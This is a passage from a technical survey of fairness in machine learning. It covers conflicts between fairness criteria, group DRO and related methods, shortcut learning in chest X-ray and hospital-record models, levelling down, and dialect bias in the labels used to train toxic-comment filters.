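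Alexandra Chouldechova proved this kind of conflict for yes-or-no predictions, in work that grew out of the COMPAS dispute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores. They considered three requirements. A score of 30%, for example, should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in each group. People who have the outcome should receive the same average score in each group. People who do not have the outcome should also receive the same average score in each group. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every outcome perfectly.

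When the outcome is rare, the conflict between fairness criteria shrinks slowly as accuracy rises. If accuracy were 99% in every CelebA cell, a "blond" prediction would be right 96% of the time for women but only 70% of the time for men. At 99.9% accuracy, those figures would be 99.6% and 96.0%. The impossibility of exact equality therefore does not necessarily imply a large gap, but in this dataset the gap stays large until the model is almost perfect.

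Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from the selection rate, the share of a group that receives a positive prediction:

$$q_g = p_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-p_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

If equalised odds holds, subtracting men's selection rate from women's gives

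$$q_{\text{women}}-q_{\text{men}} = (p_{\text{women}}-p_{\text{men}})(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

The difference in selection rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the model would call blond and non-blond people blond equally often, so its predictions would contain no information about hair colour. In the worked example, the base rates differ by 17.9 points and the true and false positive rates differ by 76.6 points, so the selection rates differ by 13.7 points.

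Worst-cell accuracy above about 84.8% rules out demographic parity on this test set, even without exact equalised odds. For example, a model that is at least 88.3% accurate in every cell must label at least 17.9% of women blond, because it correctly labels at least 88.3% of the 20.2% who are. It can label at most 13.8% of men blond, even if it correctly labels every blond man and makes as many false positives as that accuracy allows. As worst-cell accuracy approaches 100%, the share of each sex labelled blond approaches the share who are blond.

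### When unequal selection is unfair

The hair-colour model is not unfair just because it labels women and men blond at different rates. Being labelled blond brings no benefit, and equal rates would require mislabelling many people. The same gap could be unjust, though not automatically, if a positive prediction led to a loan or a police search.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical mortgage applicants. About 33% of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 10% of younger workers. A model with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups would preselect 43% of experienced workers and 34% of younger ones. Preselecting 30% of each group while keeping the true positive rate at 70% requires lowering the false positive rate to 10% for experienced workers and 26% for younger ones. Demographic parity then holds because the bank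 rejects more of the experienced applicants who would default, and young applicants who would repay gain nothing.

One argument for demographic parity is that outcome records are often missing or untrustworthy. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, note that checking demographic parity needs only the model's decisions and each person's group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends an equivalent check when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for investigation. Bargh and colleagues advise organisations to compare the groups' base rates before relying on demographic parity. This advice is sensible but hard to follow in the cases where parity is most attractive, because estimating base rates requires trustworthy outcome records.

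Another response is to question the base rates. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes an idealised world in which the outcome does not depend on the protected attribute. Base rates are equal there, so the criteria no longer conflict. Anyone applying this to real data has to judge which differences would not exist in an ideal world. For example, younger workers may repay loans less often because they are early in their careers or because employers underpay them, and a bank could reasonably treat those causes differently.

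Whether unequal selection is unfair therefore depends on why the base rates differ and on how selection affects people. Worst-cell accuracy measures neither. A high score does help rule out the explanation that the model selects fewer people from a group because it fails to recognise those who qualify.

### Building equalised odds into the training objective

A bound of 11.7 points may be too loose for a developer who wants equal error rates. Group DRO over four cells does nothing about a gap between two cells if a third cell has a higher loss than either of them. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, address this with FairDRO, which applies group DRO separately to each label:

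$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\rho}\;\sum_{a} q_a\,\mathcal{L}_{a,y}(\theta)$$

Here L_{a,y} is the average loss for people with social attribute a and label y, and q_a is the weight on that loss. The set Q_ρ contains all weights that sum to one and are within a certain distance of equal weighting, where a larger ρ allows a greater distance. For hair colour, the program compares blond women with blond men, separately compares non-blond women with non-blond men, and averages the two results.

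The inner maximum has a simple form. It equals the average loss of the groups plus the square root of ρ times the standard deviation of their losses. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the program minimises the following quantity for each label:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{w}+\mathcal{L}_{m}}{2}+\frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{2}\,\big|\mathcal{L}_{w}-\mathcal{L}_{m}\big|$$

If the loss counts mistakes, the last term penalises the difference in accuracy between women and men with the same hair colour. The term is zero for both labels exactly when equalised odds holds on the training data. With more than two labels, Jung and colleagues use its natural extension, equal accuracy across groups for each label. They report that their method trades off accuracy and fairness better than rival methods on tabular, image and text datasets.

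The method can encourage levelling down when ρ is above 1, because the better-served group's loss then gets a negative weight and the objective improves when that loss rises. At ρ = 1, the expression equals the larger of the two losses, so the method is ordinary group DRO within a label.

Suppose the error is 5% for blond women and 12% for blond men. With ρ = 4, the expression is 8.5% + 7% = 15.5%. Raising the error for blond women to 12% closes the gap and reduces the expression to 12%, although the error falls for neither group. With ρ = 0.25, the expression is 10.25% for the original model, which is below 12%, so the objective would favor keeping that model. A developer who uses FairDRO should therefore report accuracy in each cell as well as the gap.

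The equivalence with equalised odds holds only for counts of mistakes on the training data, whereas practical training replaces those counts with a smooth loss. A network that fits its training data perfectly has no equalised-odds gap on that data, so the penalty disappears. The CelebA networks that scored 41.1% on their worst test cell fit their training data almost perfectly. Like group DRO, FairDRO needs a group label for every training example, and it treats both the group labels and the hair-colour labels as correct.

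### Certifying a fairness gap under distribution shift

An equalised-odds gap measured on one dataset may widen when the data change. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use DRO to audit a finished model for this risk. They calculate the largest fairness gap that any distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the test data could produce. If that gap is below a tolerance, the model passes.

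An algorithm measures how far each example lies from the decision boundary, which separates inputs the model classifies as blond from those it does not. It then moves examples across the boundary, up to a limit on the total distance moved, choosing those that widen the gap most for the distance they travel. Small cells are much easier to disturb because moving one blond man across the boundary changes the true positive rate for men by 1/180, while moving one blond woman across changes the rate for women by only 1/2,480.

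A simpler condition, which assumes that no example moves farther than a distance δ, makes the cost of a small cell explicit:

$$\text{measured gap}+\frac{\text{share of all examples within } \delta \text{ of the boundary}}{\text{share of all examples in the smaller cell}}\;\le\;\text{tolerance}$$

Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA test images. If 0.1% of all images lay within δ of the boundary, the ratio of these percentages would add about 11 points to the measured gap in true positive rates. The exact calculation can give a lower figure, but a developer would still struggle to certify a small gap for such a small group.

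Ehyaei and colleagues tested the exact method on home-equity credit applications. They trained 10,000 models, each on a different sample of 1,000 applications, and compared the worst-case gap estimated from the sample with the gap on the full dataset. The worst-case estimate was usually larger, as it must be to serve as a certificate. Their mathematical guarantee for samples holds only with enough data and a suitable distance, so it does not make every small audit reliable.

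The certificate covers only changes in the inputs. Ehyaei and colleagues do not allow changes to anyone's label or group, which keeps the size of every cell fixed. For CelebA, the certificate could cover small changes in the photographs, such as different lighting, but not a population with more blond men. Changes in cell sizes matter less for equalised odds, which compares rates within cells, but they matter a great deal for demographic parity, so a certified model could fail that criterion if base rates changed. The method does not cover predictive parity, which compares people who received the same prediction.

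FairDRO and the Wasserstein certificate both rely on accurate group membership. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) calculate that if 5% of a group's members have the wrong group label, and the recorded group has the right size, a fairness constraint that holds on the recorded groups can fail by up to five points on the true group. Their robust version enforces the constraint for every possible group distribution consistent with this error rate. It protects the true groups only if the developer knows an upper limit on the error rate, perhaps from a smaller dataset that records both the true and the noisy group labels. If the developer overestimates the error rate, the constraint becomes stricter than necessary.

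In an extra experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO with imperfect groups. They replaced CelebA's gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, including eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 training groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four cells, compared with 86.7% when it used the gender label and 37.8% for ERM. The largest possible gap between women and men in either error rate was 21.1 points, up from 13.3 with the gender label. Sagawa and colleagues could measure the drop in accuracy only because the test images also had gender labels.

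## Robust training on chest X-rays and hospital records

A diagnostic model that uses a patient's sex to predict disease may fail at a hospital where the link between sex and disease is reversed. It is also likely to make different mistakes about men and women. Removing the model's reliance on sex should therefore make it more robust and fairer, and Makar and D'Amour prove that it does under certain conditions. In larger studies of medical data, this benefit has been much harder to obtain.

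### When equalised odds makes a model robust

Makar and D'Amour study a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Both the disease and the patient's sex affect the image, but neither causes the other. Sex and pneumonia may still be correlated in a dataset because of how the data was collected, for example if one clinic contributed mostly sick women and healthy men. A model trained on these images can learn to treat signs of a female body as evidence of pneumonia.

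Suppose the model moves to a hospital where pneumonia is equally common overall, but the proportions of men and women among the sick and the healthy are different. Its risk there, meaning its expected loss, is a weighted average over four cells:

$$R_t=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} P(y)\,\big[P_t(\text{men}\mid y)\,R_{\text{men},y}+P_t(\text{women}\mid y)\,R_{\text{women},y}\big]$$

Here P(y) is the share of patients with disease status y, P_t(men | y) is the share of men among those patients at the new hospital, and R_{men,y} is the average loss on those men. The images within each cell look the same at both hospitals, so the four R values do not change. Under equalised odds, the average loss is the same for men and women with the same disease status. Since the shares of men and women sum to one, the expression in brackets equals that common loss for any mix of the sexes. The model therefore has the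 same risk at every such hospital, a property called risk invariance.

Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and in the training data 90% of the pneumonia patients are women and 90% of the healthy patients are men. At the new hospital, the sexes are reversed.

| | Model that relies on sex | Model with equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumonia, women | 5% | 20% |
| Missed pneumonia, men | 60% | 20% |
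| False alarms, women | 30% | 10% |
| False alarms, men | 2% | 10% |
| Overall error, training mix | 6.5% | 13% |
| Overall error, reversed mix | 35.4% | 13% |

The model that relies on sex makes half as many mistakes as the other model on the training data, but nearly three times as many after the reversal. Worst-cell accuracy gives some warning of this, because overall error can't exceed the error in the worst cell, however the mix of cells changes. That error is 60% for the model that relies on sex and 20% for the other.

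The converse also holds when the loss counts mistakes. If the risk is the same for every mix of the sexes, men and women with the same disease status must have the same error rate. Makar and D'Amour instead use scores between 0 and 1 with a smooth loss. The converse does not always hold there, because two groups can have the same average loss but different scores. They prove the converse for the risk-invariant model with the lowest risk. That model uses only the image features that the disease produces. Among patients with the same disease status, those features carry no information about sex, so the scores have the same distribution for men and women.

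The proof requires the disease to affect the image in ways that a model can separate from the effects of sex. Makar and D'Amour consider this plausible for pneumonia. It would be less plausible for age and heart conditions, because the same condition can look very different on a child's electrocardiogram and an adult's. The disease must also cause the input, so the proof does not cover predicting heart disease from environmental risk factors. Finally, the training data must include every combination of sex and disease that the model will meet later.

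### The pneumonia experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested their results on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept 21,232 studies that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality. They removed healthy women from the training data until it had the mix in the example above, with pneumonia in about 79% of the women and 5% of the men. A model based only on sex would be 90% accurate on this data. Across the six test sets, its accuracy would range from 95% down to 10%.

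The researchers trained four neural networks. The first had standard training. They penalised the second for representing men and women with the same disease status differently, which targets equalised odds directly. For the third, they reweighted the data to make sex and disease independent, then penalised any remaining difference between the sexes. The fourth had the same penalty as the third but no reweighting, which targets demographic parity.

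The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The standard network did best on data like its training data, but its performance fell fastest as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. The reweighted network did best on the test sets least like the training data. It also came closer to equalised odds than the network trained directly to satisfy them.

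The direct method worked poorly because it had too few examples to compare. Each batch of 64 images included about 19 that showed pneumonia, and only about two of those came from men. Reweighting lets the program compare all the men in a batch with all the women, but a few rare patients can receive very large weights when the groups' base rates differ greatly.

Training for demographic parity did not make the network robust. Its average scores for men and women were more equal than the reweighted network's, but its performance varied more across the test sets. When 79% of women and 5% of men are ill, a model can equalise their average scores only by scoring women too low or men too high for their condition. The network did this by learning the opposite association between sex and pneumonia, which is also a shortcut.

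This is good evidence that the theory works when its assumptions hold. However, the researchers created the correlation themselves and tested only the kind of change that the proof covers.

The appropriate fairness criterion can depend on what caused the correlation. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) examine which criterion ensures that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group. If people were included in the dataset partly because of their group and their true label, the criterion is equalised odds. If group affects only how officials record the outcome, as when police record more of one group's crimes, the criterion is demographic parity. If people were included because of their group and the model's inputs, as with a bank's customers, those who receive the same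 prediction must be equally likely to have a positive label in each group, a condition that includes predictive parity. A hospital that finds a correlation between sex and pneumonia in its records therefore needs to know what caused it before choosing a criterion.

### Hospital records where standard training was hard to beat

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested robust training on ordinary hospital records with no deliberately added shortcut. The largest of their three databases covered 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. The other two held intensive-care records for 21,139 patients at a Boston hospital and 30,680 patients across the United States. The models predicted death in hospital in all three databases. For the Stanford patients, they also predicted a stay of at least seven days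 and readmission within 30 days.

The baseline was standard training on all patients together (pooled ERM). The researchers compared it with training a separate model for each group, training on batches with equal numbers of patients from each group, choosing the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of group DRO. They defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

With few exceptions, no method beat pooled ERM for any group. The few improvements were small, and most were in calibration error, the average difference between the predicted risk and the actual frequency of the outcome. In predicting deaths at Stanford, balanced batches reduced this error for Black patients from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points. Group DRO's only gain on that task was a similar reduction for patients aged 75 to 90. When the groups were age bands, group DRO also lowered the AUC and raised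 the loss, particularly for younger patients.

Part of the difficulty lies in deciding which group is worst off. The results of pooled ERM for deaths at Stanford show why.

| Age | Patients | Died in hospital | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 0.79 |
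| 75–89 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 0.73 |

The youngest and oldest patients have equally poor AUC. Their average losses differ, because loss is higher in groups where deaths are more common. A model that predicted each group's death rate for every patient in it would have a loss of about 0.17 for the oldest group and 0.04 for patients aged 30 to 44. Group DRO based on loss would therefore tend to concentrate on the oldest patients even if the model ranked them well. Pfohl and colleagues tested one version that corrected for the death rate and another that used AUC to identify the worst group. Neither consistently beat pooled ERM, and the version that used AUC harmed younger patients most.

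Group DRO can help when a model gains accuracy on one group by losing it on another. A large network with plenty of data may be able to fit every group at once, leaving no such tradeoff for group DRO to correct. The separate models generally did no better than the shared one, which supports this explanation. Słowik and Bottou recommend comparing separate and shared models before using DRO.

Much of the remaining error probably comes from scarce data and from outcomes that are hard to predict on admission. Only about 170 of the youngest Stanford patients died, and about 40 of those deaths would fall in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for that group's AUC runs from 0.64 to 0.80. Giving those deaths more weight in training adds no information about why young patients die.

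Pfohl and colleagues advise developers to collect more records from poorly served groups or measure additional features that make the outcome easier to predict. They caution that robust training may still help with simpler models, smaller datasets or extreme imbalance. They looked at one attribute at a time, which could hide poor results for intersecting groups such as older Black women. They do not conclude that standard training produces equitable care, which also depends on what a model predicts and how doctors use it.

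### Levelling down in a cancer-screening model

When training cannot improve results for the worst-served group, a developer can still close the gap by making results worse for everyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this levelling down with an imagined lung cancer model that has lower recall (true positive rate) for Black patients than for white patients. The developer can instead raise recall for Black patients by flagging more borderline cases among them as high risk. This causes more false alarms, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan.

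Suppose this raises recall for Black patients from 60% to 70%, while recall for white patients is 80%. Raising it further for Black patients would cause too many false alarms. The developer could equalise recall by relabelling some white patients as low risk. For every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the model would miss another 100, and no Black patient would benefit.

Developers rarely intend this result. A rule that requires equal recall does not specify a level, so a model with 50% recall in both groups satisfies it as well as one with 90%. Developers then usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and the way to equalize recall with the smallest loss of accuracy is often to change some of these predictions in each group, from negative to positive in one and from positive to negative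 in the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They concede that the results do not show whether the losses were necessary, and they criticise the common practice of reporting only the gap between groups, which hides which groups were made worse off. They also cite stronger evidence from Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced recall gaps by lowering average recall for every group.

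Levelling down is sometimes defensible. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Taking an advantage away from one group can also be necessary when groups compete for something scarce, such as funding for college sports. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that neither justification fits cancer detection, because finding one patient's cancer does not use up anything that another patient needs. Their argument is persuasive for the prediction itself, but less clearly so when a hospital has a fixed number of scans to offer, since flagging more people in one group may then delay scans for another.

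Their alternative is to set a minimum for each group, such as 75% recall. Lowering a better-served group's recall does not help meet it, but someone still has to choose the minimum and decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

### Minimising the worst error instead of equalising errors

Group DRO does not require groups to have equal error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, compare a model that minimises the worst group's error with one that gives every group the same error. Suppose the equal-error model has 20% error in every group. The minimax model has the lowest worst-group error available from the same type of model, so none of its groups can have an error above 20%, and some may have a lower one.

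Under a minimax objective, a model that is worse for one group scores better only if the worst-off group gains. This is the best answer to the objection that worst-group training levels down. In the cancer example, minimising the worst miss rate would give no reason to reduce recall for white patients once recall for Black patients had stopped improving.

A minimax objective can still allow higher error in one group without benefiting another. Suppose one model has errors of 20%, 10% and 5% in three groups, and another has errors of 20%, 19% and 5%. Both have the same worst error, so the objective ranks them equally, even though the second is worse for one group and better for none. *Minimax Group Fairness* suggests choosing the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error below a chosen limit. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes minimising the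 worst error first, then the second worst, and so on. Either rule would choose the first model.

The choice of error also matters because a screening model can reduce its miss rate to zero in every group by flagging every patient. Diana and colleagues therefore minimise overall error while capping the miss rate or false alarm rate in each group.

These results describe the best possible solution to the training problem. An actual training run may not find that solution, and performance on new patients may differ from performance on the training data. In the Stanford records, group DRO worsened predictions for younger patients and, at most, slightly improved calibration for the oldest. A developer who wants to rule out levelling down has to compare every group's results with those of standard training.

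### Choosing groups that match the cause of the errors

Robust training can also fail because it uses the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Other researchers later found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the model used as signs of disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. Once the test images were balanced for these objects, the difference in performance between the sexes disappeared.

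A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so it appears mainly on X-rays of patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. A model that relies on drains to detect a collapsed lung will do worst on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six newer models that learn from images paired with text, and all six performed worse on collapsed lungs without a drain.

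Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem in four datasets. In their CheXpert version, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was a pacemaker. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis. Standard training scored 90% on validation data that resembled the training data and 66% on the test data.

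They then applied group DRO and a simpler method, which samples each group equally often, using different definitions of the groups. The table averages results over both methods and all four datasets. The "clue" is the pacemaker in CheXpert and an equivalent feature in the other datasets. The "affected attribute" is sex in CheXpert, and the last two columns compare the two groups it defines.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap |
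|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Affected attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Affected attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Clue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Clue, affected attribute and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Training on the groups with unequal results was no better than training on random groups because of how reweighting works. In CheXpert, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in at least 80% of the images in every group defined by sex and diagnosis. Reweighting those groups therefore cannot bring the match below 80%, whereas in the test data it is 50%. Groups defined by pacemaker and diagnosis allow the program to give more weight to the images where the two don't match.

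The lesson applies only to training. A hospital worried about results for women should still measure those results, but it may need to train with a different set of groups to improve them.

These findings offer another possible explanation for the disappointing results on hospital records. Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by demographic attributes alone, and those groups would not necessarily expose a shortcut in the records. Alloula and colleagues knew the cause of the errors because they had created it, and they had a label for it on every image. They acknowledge that developers seldom know the cause or have such labels. Some mistakes in the labels are tolerable, since performance declined once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong but stayed better than with standard training.

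### Unequal error rates from a shared threshold

A model may also rank patients equally well in every group and still have unequal error rates. This happens when one group's scores are higher overall and the hospital uses the same threshold for everyone. That group will then have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

Chest X-ray models often seem to have different false positive rates across racial groups even when their AUC does not differ significantly. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models for 13 findings at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But at one hospital, 107 models had a significant difference in false positive rates, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 images without the finding.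 At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median of six.

The pattern persisted in 299 further models, including some built on networks trained on racially balanced images. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test this remedy. A higher threshold for one group reduces its false alarms but also misses more disease, and separate thresholds require a hospital to consider a patient's race when reading an X-ray.

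False positive rates can differ between groups even when the scores are accurate. If a disease is more common in one group and the scores reflect true risk, a larger share of that group's healthy members will usually exceed a shared threshold. Raising the worst group's AUC would not remove this conflict between equalised odds and accurate risk scores.

### Whether fairness survives a move to another hospital

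Robust training would be especially valuable if a model that was fair at one hospital stayed fair at the next. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, using standard training, group DRO and four other methods, then tested them on five datasets from elsewhere, including Spain and Vietnam. They measured how often the models missed disease in each group.

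On new images from the Boston hospital, models from standard training missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and some other methods closed this gap with little loss in overall AUC. These results are much more favourable than those on hospital records. One likely reason is that the X-ray models used a shortcut that training could remove. Models whose internal features revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps. The two studies also used different measures. Yang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates, which a method can close without improving predictions for any group. They found that models with smaller gaps sometimes had worse calibration.

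The gains often did not transfer. Yang and colleagues compared models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98, so the models with the smallest gaps in Boston nearly always had the smallest gaps elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were weak. Overall AUC transferred much more reliably.

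One model was trained on the Stanford images in CheXpert to recognise healthy X-rays. At Stanford, it wrongly labelled sick women and men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. No one could have predicted from the Stanford results that the rate would rise more for women.

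Makar and D'Amour's theorem is consistent with these findings because it covers only a change in the link between a disease and a patient attribute. Hospitals can also differ in their equipment, their patients and how common the disease is. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between datasets in the images and the frequency of disease.

Developers with data from only one hospital can still improve their chances of small fairness gaps at other hospitals. Across 42 tests at other sites, models whose internal features encoded the least information about patients' demographics had smaller gaps, on average, than models chosen for the smallest gap in Boston. The best training method penalised a network whenever a second network could predict a patient's group from the first network's features. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing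 demographic information can create new bias. Its chest X-ray experiment trains and tests on the same altered mix of patients, so it does not show what happens at a new hospital.

Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each dataset, which a hospital can do only if it has its own labelled images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models moved to another institution typically still detected most disease but raised many more false alarms. A model that a developer has verified to stay within a limit on false alarms at one hospital may therefore exceed that limit for every group at another.

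Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI at outside hospitals. They recommend that hospitals monitor each group's results for as long as they use a model. Collecting enough results for small groups will take time. Lotfinia and colleagues' test data recorded the race of more than 15,000 patients from two hospitals, but only 552 were Hispanic, all from the same hospital.

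## Biased labels in toxic-comment filters and a health-care algorithm

Monitoring each group's error rate only helps if the labels that define an error are right. Many toxic-comment filters learn from the judgements of human annotators, who may misjudge one dialect more often than another.

### A perfect score on biased labels

Suppose a website receives 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, A and B, and 100 posts in each are actually toxic. Annotators recognise every toxic post, but they mislabel 10% of the harmless posts in dialect A and 2% of those in dialect B as toxic.

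| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless posts that annotators mark as toxic | 90 | 18 |
| All posts labelled toxic | 190 | 118 |
| Accuracy on posts labelled toxic, for a filter that matches every label | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on posts labelled toxic, for a filter that removes only toxic posts | 52.6% | 84.7% |

A filter that matches every label is 100% accurate in all four cells of dialect and label, and it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity when measured against those labels. Yet it removes harmless posts five times as often in dialect A as in the other dialect. A filter that classified every post correctly would score only 52.6% in its worst cell, because each harmless post mislabelled as toxic would count as a miss. Group DRO would give that cell extra weight and push the filter towards the annotators'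 mistakes.

Demographic parity does not depend on labels, so it would reveal a difference between the dialects. The filter that matches every label removes 19% of posts in dialect A and 11.8% in dialect B. But the same gap could appear if a larger share of posts in dialect A were actually toxic.

A high worst-cell score can even guarantee that the filter treats the two dialects unequally. Suppose the filter matches 95% of the labels in every cell. In dialect A, it can leave up at most 5% of the 190 posts labelled toxic, so it must remove at least 80 of the 90 harmless posts mislabelled as toxic, or 8.9% of all harmless posts in that dialect. In dialect B, it can remove at most the 18 mislabelled posts and 5% of the 882 posts labelled harmless, or 6.9% of all harmless posts in that dialect.

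A model can reproduce annotators' mistakes on new posts only if those mistakes follow a pattern in the text, such as features of a dialect. If the mistakes were random, a model could not predict them. The posts labelled harmless would then be a fair sample of the harmless posts in each dialect, and the false positive rate on them would be accurate.

### How dialect affects toxicity labels

Annotators' judgements vary with dialect, as Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, which crowdworkers had labelled for hateful or offensive language, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets more likely to be in African American English were also more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42)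 or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

A classifier trained on the smaller collection was 94.3% accurate on tweets in African American English and 87.5% accurate on tweets in white-aligned English. But it wrongly called 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Its accuracy on African American English could still be high because annotators had labeled nearly all of those tweets offensive. Given the overall error of 5.7%, at most about 12% of them could have had another label. If the groups were the two dialects, worst-group accuracy would be 87.5%, and white-aligned English would appear to be served worse.

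*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports a similar dialect pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

These false positive rates show that the classifier exaggerated a pattern in the labels, not that the labels were wrong. To test the labels, Sap and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who were told the dialect, and to 30.1% among those told to consider the author's likely race.

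The extra information may have corrected misreadings, or it may have made some workers reluctant to seem prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three-quarters of the workers were white. Linguistic evidence indicates that at least some such tweets are harmless. Speakers of African American English understand "I saw his ass yesterday" as harmless, but Perspective, a toxicity detector from Alphabet's Jigsaw, gave it a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday."

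### What a CivilComments score measures

The usual benchmark for worst-group accuracy on toxic comments is CivilComments, a collection of about 450,000 comments on online articles. Most researchers use the version in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift. Annotators recorded whether each comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Each identity defines two groups, the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention it, and the score is the lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups.

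On the CivilComments dataset, ERM was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate in the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. This was the only dataset in *WILDS* on which group DRO clearly beat ERM.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) interprets a good score as evidence that a model does not tend to treat identity as a sign of toxicity. This is partly reasonable. A worst-group accuracy of 70% means that, for each of the eight identities, a filter wrongly flags at most 30% of the comments that mention it and are labelled non-toxic, compared with at most 44% for ERM. However, the groups are based on whom a comment mentions, whereas Sap and colleagues were concerned with who wrote it. A harmless comment in African American English that mentions no identity is in none of the 16 groups.

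The score also depends heavily on how researchers define the groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added 56 groups for comments that mention two identities, such as non-toxic comments about both Black people and women, and every method's score fell, including group DRO's. Park and colleagues note that some researchers use only four groups, so published scores are not all comparable. In one ordinary diagnostic run with finer identity labels, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) found the lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, which means the model wrongly flagged more than half of them.

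### Debiased training compared with relabelling

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether training a model to ignore dialect removes the bias. They tried several methods on 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections. None of the methods was group DRO, but most shared its limitation of leaving the recorded labels unchanged.

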